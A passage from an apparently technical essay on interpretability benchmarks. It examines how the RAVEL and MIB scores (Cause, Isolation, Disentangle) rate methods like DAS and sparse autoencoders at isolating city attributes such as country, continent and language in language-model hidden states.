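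We can correct for this by measuring how much of the distance from the floor to 100 a method covers. On Gemma, DAS covers 33% for country ((67 − 51)/(100 − 51)), 33% for language and 61% for continent. On Llama, the figures are 27%, 30% and 55%. By this measure, country is hardly more difficult than language. Continent is much easier than both, perhaps because a method has to distinguish only six values.

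*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes hidden states by regions, each with its own local directions. It scores 63% for country on Llama-3.1 8B, close to DAS. However, it also scores 63% in each of the last eight layers, where the neuron mask and the sparse autoencoder fall to about the level of a random subspace. That difference needs an explanation before the 63% can count as evidence of a better country feature.

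### A generator test without true factors

Cause and Isolation closely resemble consistency and restrictiveness, the two halves of Shu and colleagues' generator test. The edited hidden state shares its country feature with Tokyo, so consistency requires the same country as Tokyo, which Cause measures. It shares everything else with Paris, so restrictiveness requires Paris's other attributes, which Isolation measures. Shu and colleagues require both properties, whereas averaging the two scores lets a high one offset a low one.

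The encoder half of the earlier tests cannot be run here because it requires changing a true factor. We cannot change the country Paris is in, and no real city differs from Paris only in its country, so we cannot calculate an IRS for the hidden state. The only evidence about the edited "country" is the model's answer.

Features can pass this test for the wrong reasons. Muratore and Mathis warn that several subspaces may pass equally well, and that a subspace can change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the variable it should represent. Karvonen and colleagues add that changing a few latents can change the answer even when the concept is spread over many. A high Cause score therefore shows that F can control the answer, but not that F holds all the model's information about the country.

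### Attributes that imply one another

Isolation also assumes that each attribute should be able to change alone. This is doubtful for cities, because a city in Japan is also in Asia. If a swap makes the model place Paris in Japan and the model then gives Paris's continent as Asia, that answer is consistent with the swap, but Isolation counts it as an error.

Suppose a swap between cities on different continents always changes the country, and the continent with it, but never changes the language. Its Cause score is 1, its Isolation score is 0.5 and its Disentangle score is 0.75. The imperfect feature in the first table scored higher, at 0.775, although it transferred the country less often and sometimes changed the language.

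The causal model behind MIB explicitly assumes that a city determines its country, continent and language separately, and that the prompt selects which of them to output. It has no arrow from country to continent. If a language model worked out the continent from the country, it would get a low score however neatly it stored the country, because the causal model would be wrong.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose attributes that are related in different ways. Country entails continent, timezone predicts country without entailing it, and latitude and longitude are only weakly related but have the same kind of answer. The researchers accept that there may be no feature that scores 1 on both Cause and Isolation, but argue that a failure to separate two attributes is itself "an insight into how knowledge is structured in the model". The benchmark can still rank methods, since all of them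 face the same limit.

Their results give this reply some support. All five supervised methods failed to separate the same two pairs of attributes, country from language and latitude from longitude, despite having different training objectives. Entailment does not explain this pattern, because neither latitude nor longitude implies the other. Multi-task DAS also largely separated country from continent, even though country implies continent, so Llama2-7B can evidently be made to place Paris in both Japan and Europe.

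But a failure to separate two attributes is informative about the model only if the search was good enough. All five methods looked for linear directions in the hidden state of a single token, so they would have missed other kinds of features and features spread over several tokens. A successful separation is also ambiguous, because multi-task training rewards swaps that leave the continent unchanged and so may find directions that block an inference the model would normally make.

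Sparse autoencoders have their own difficulty when one concept implies another. If India implies Asia, an autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by learning "India" and "Asia except India" instead of a general latent for Asia. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption and measure it separately. *C²R* (2026) reduces absorption by changing the training, but RAVEL scores stayed about the same. This may be because the trained mask can select both latents, which together cover Asia.

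Whether Isolation is the right requirement depends on the purpose. Someone correcting a false belief about a city's country wants the continent to change too. Someone testing whether the model stores the two separately needs to rule out that it infers the continent from the country, and could do so by holding the continent fixed, as with the pendulum's shadow. If copying Tokyo's country feature into the Paris run changes the model's continent answer from Europe to Asia, the experimenter would repeat the copy while keeping the continent feature at its Paris value in every later layer. If the answer returns to Europe, the model was inferring the continent from the country. If it stays Asia, either the country feature also carries the continent or the continent feature is incomplete.
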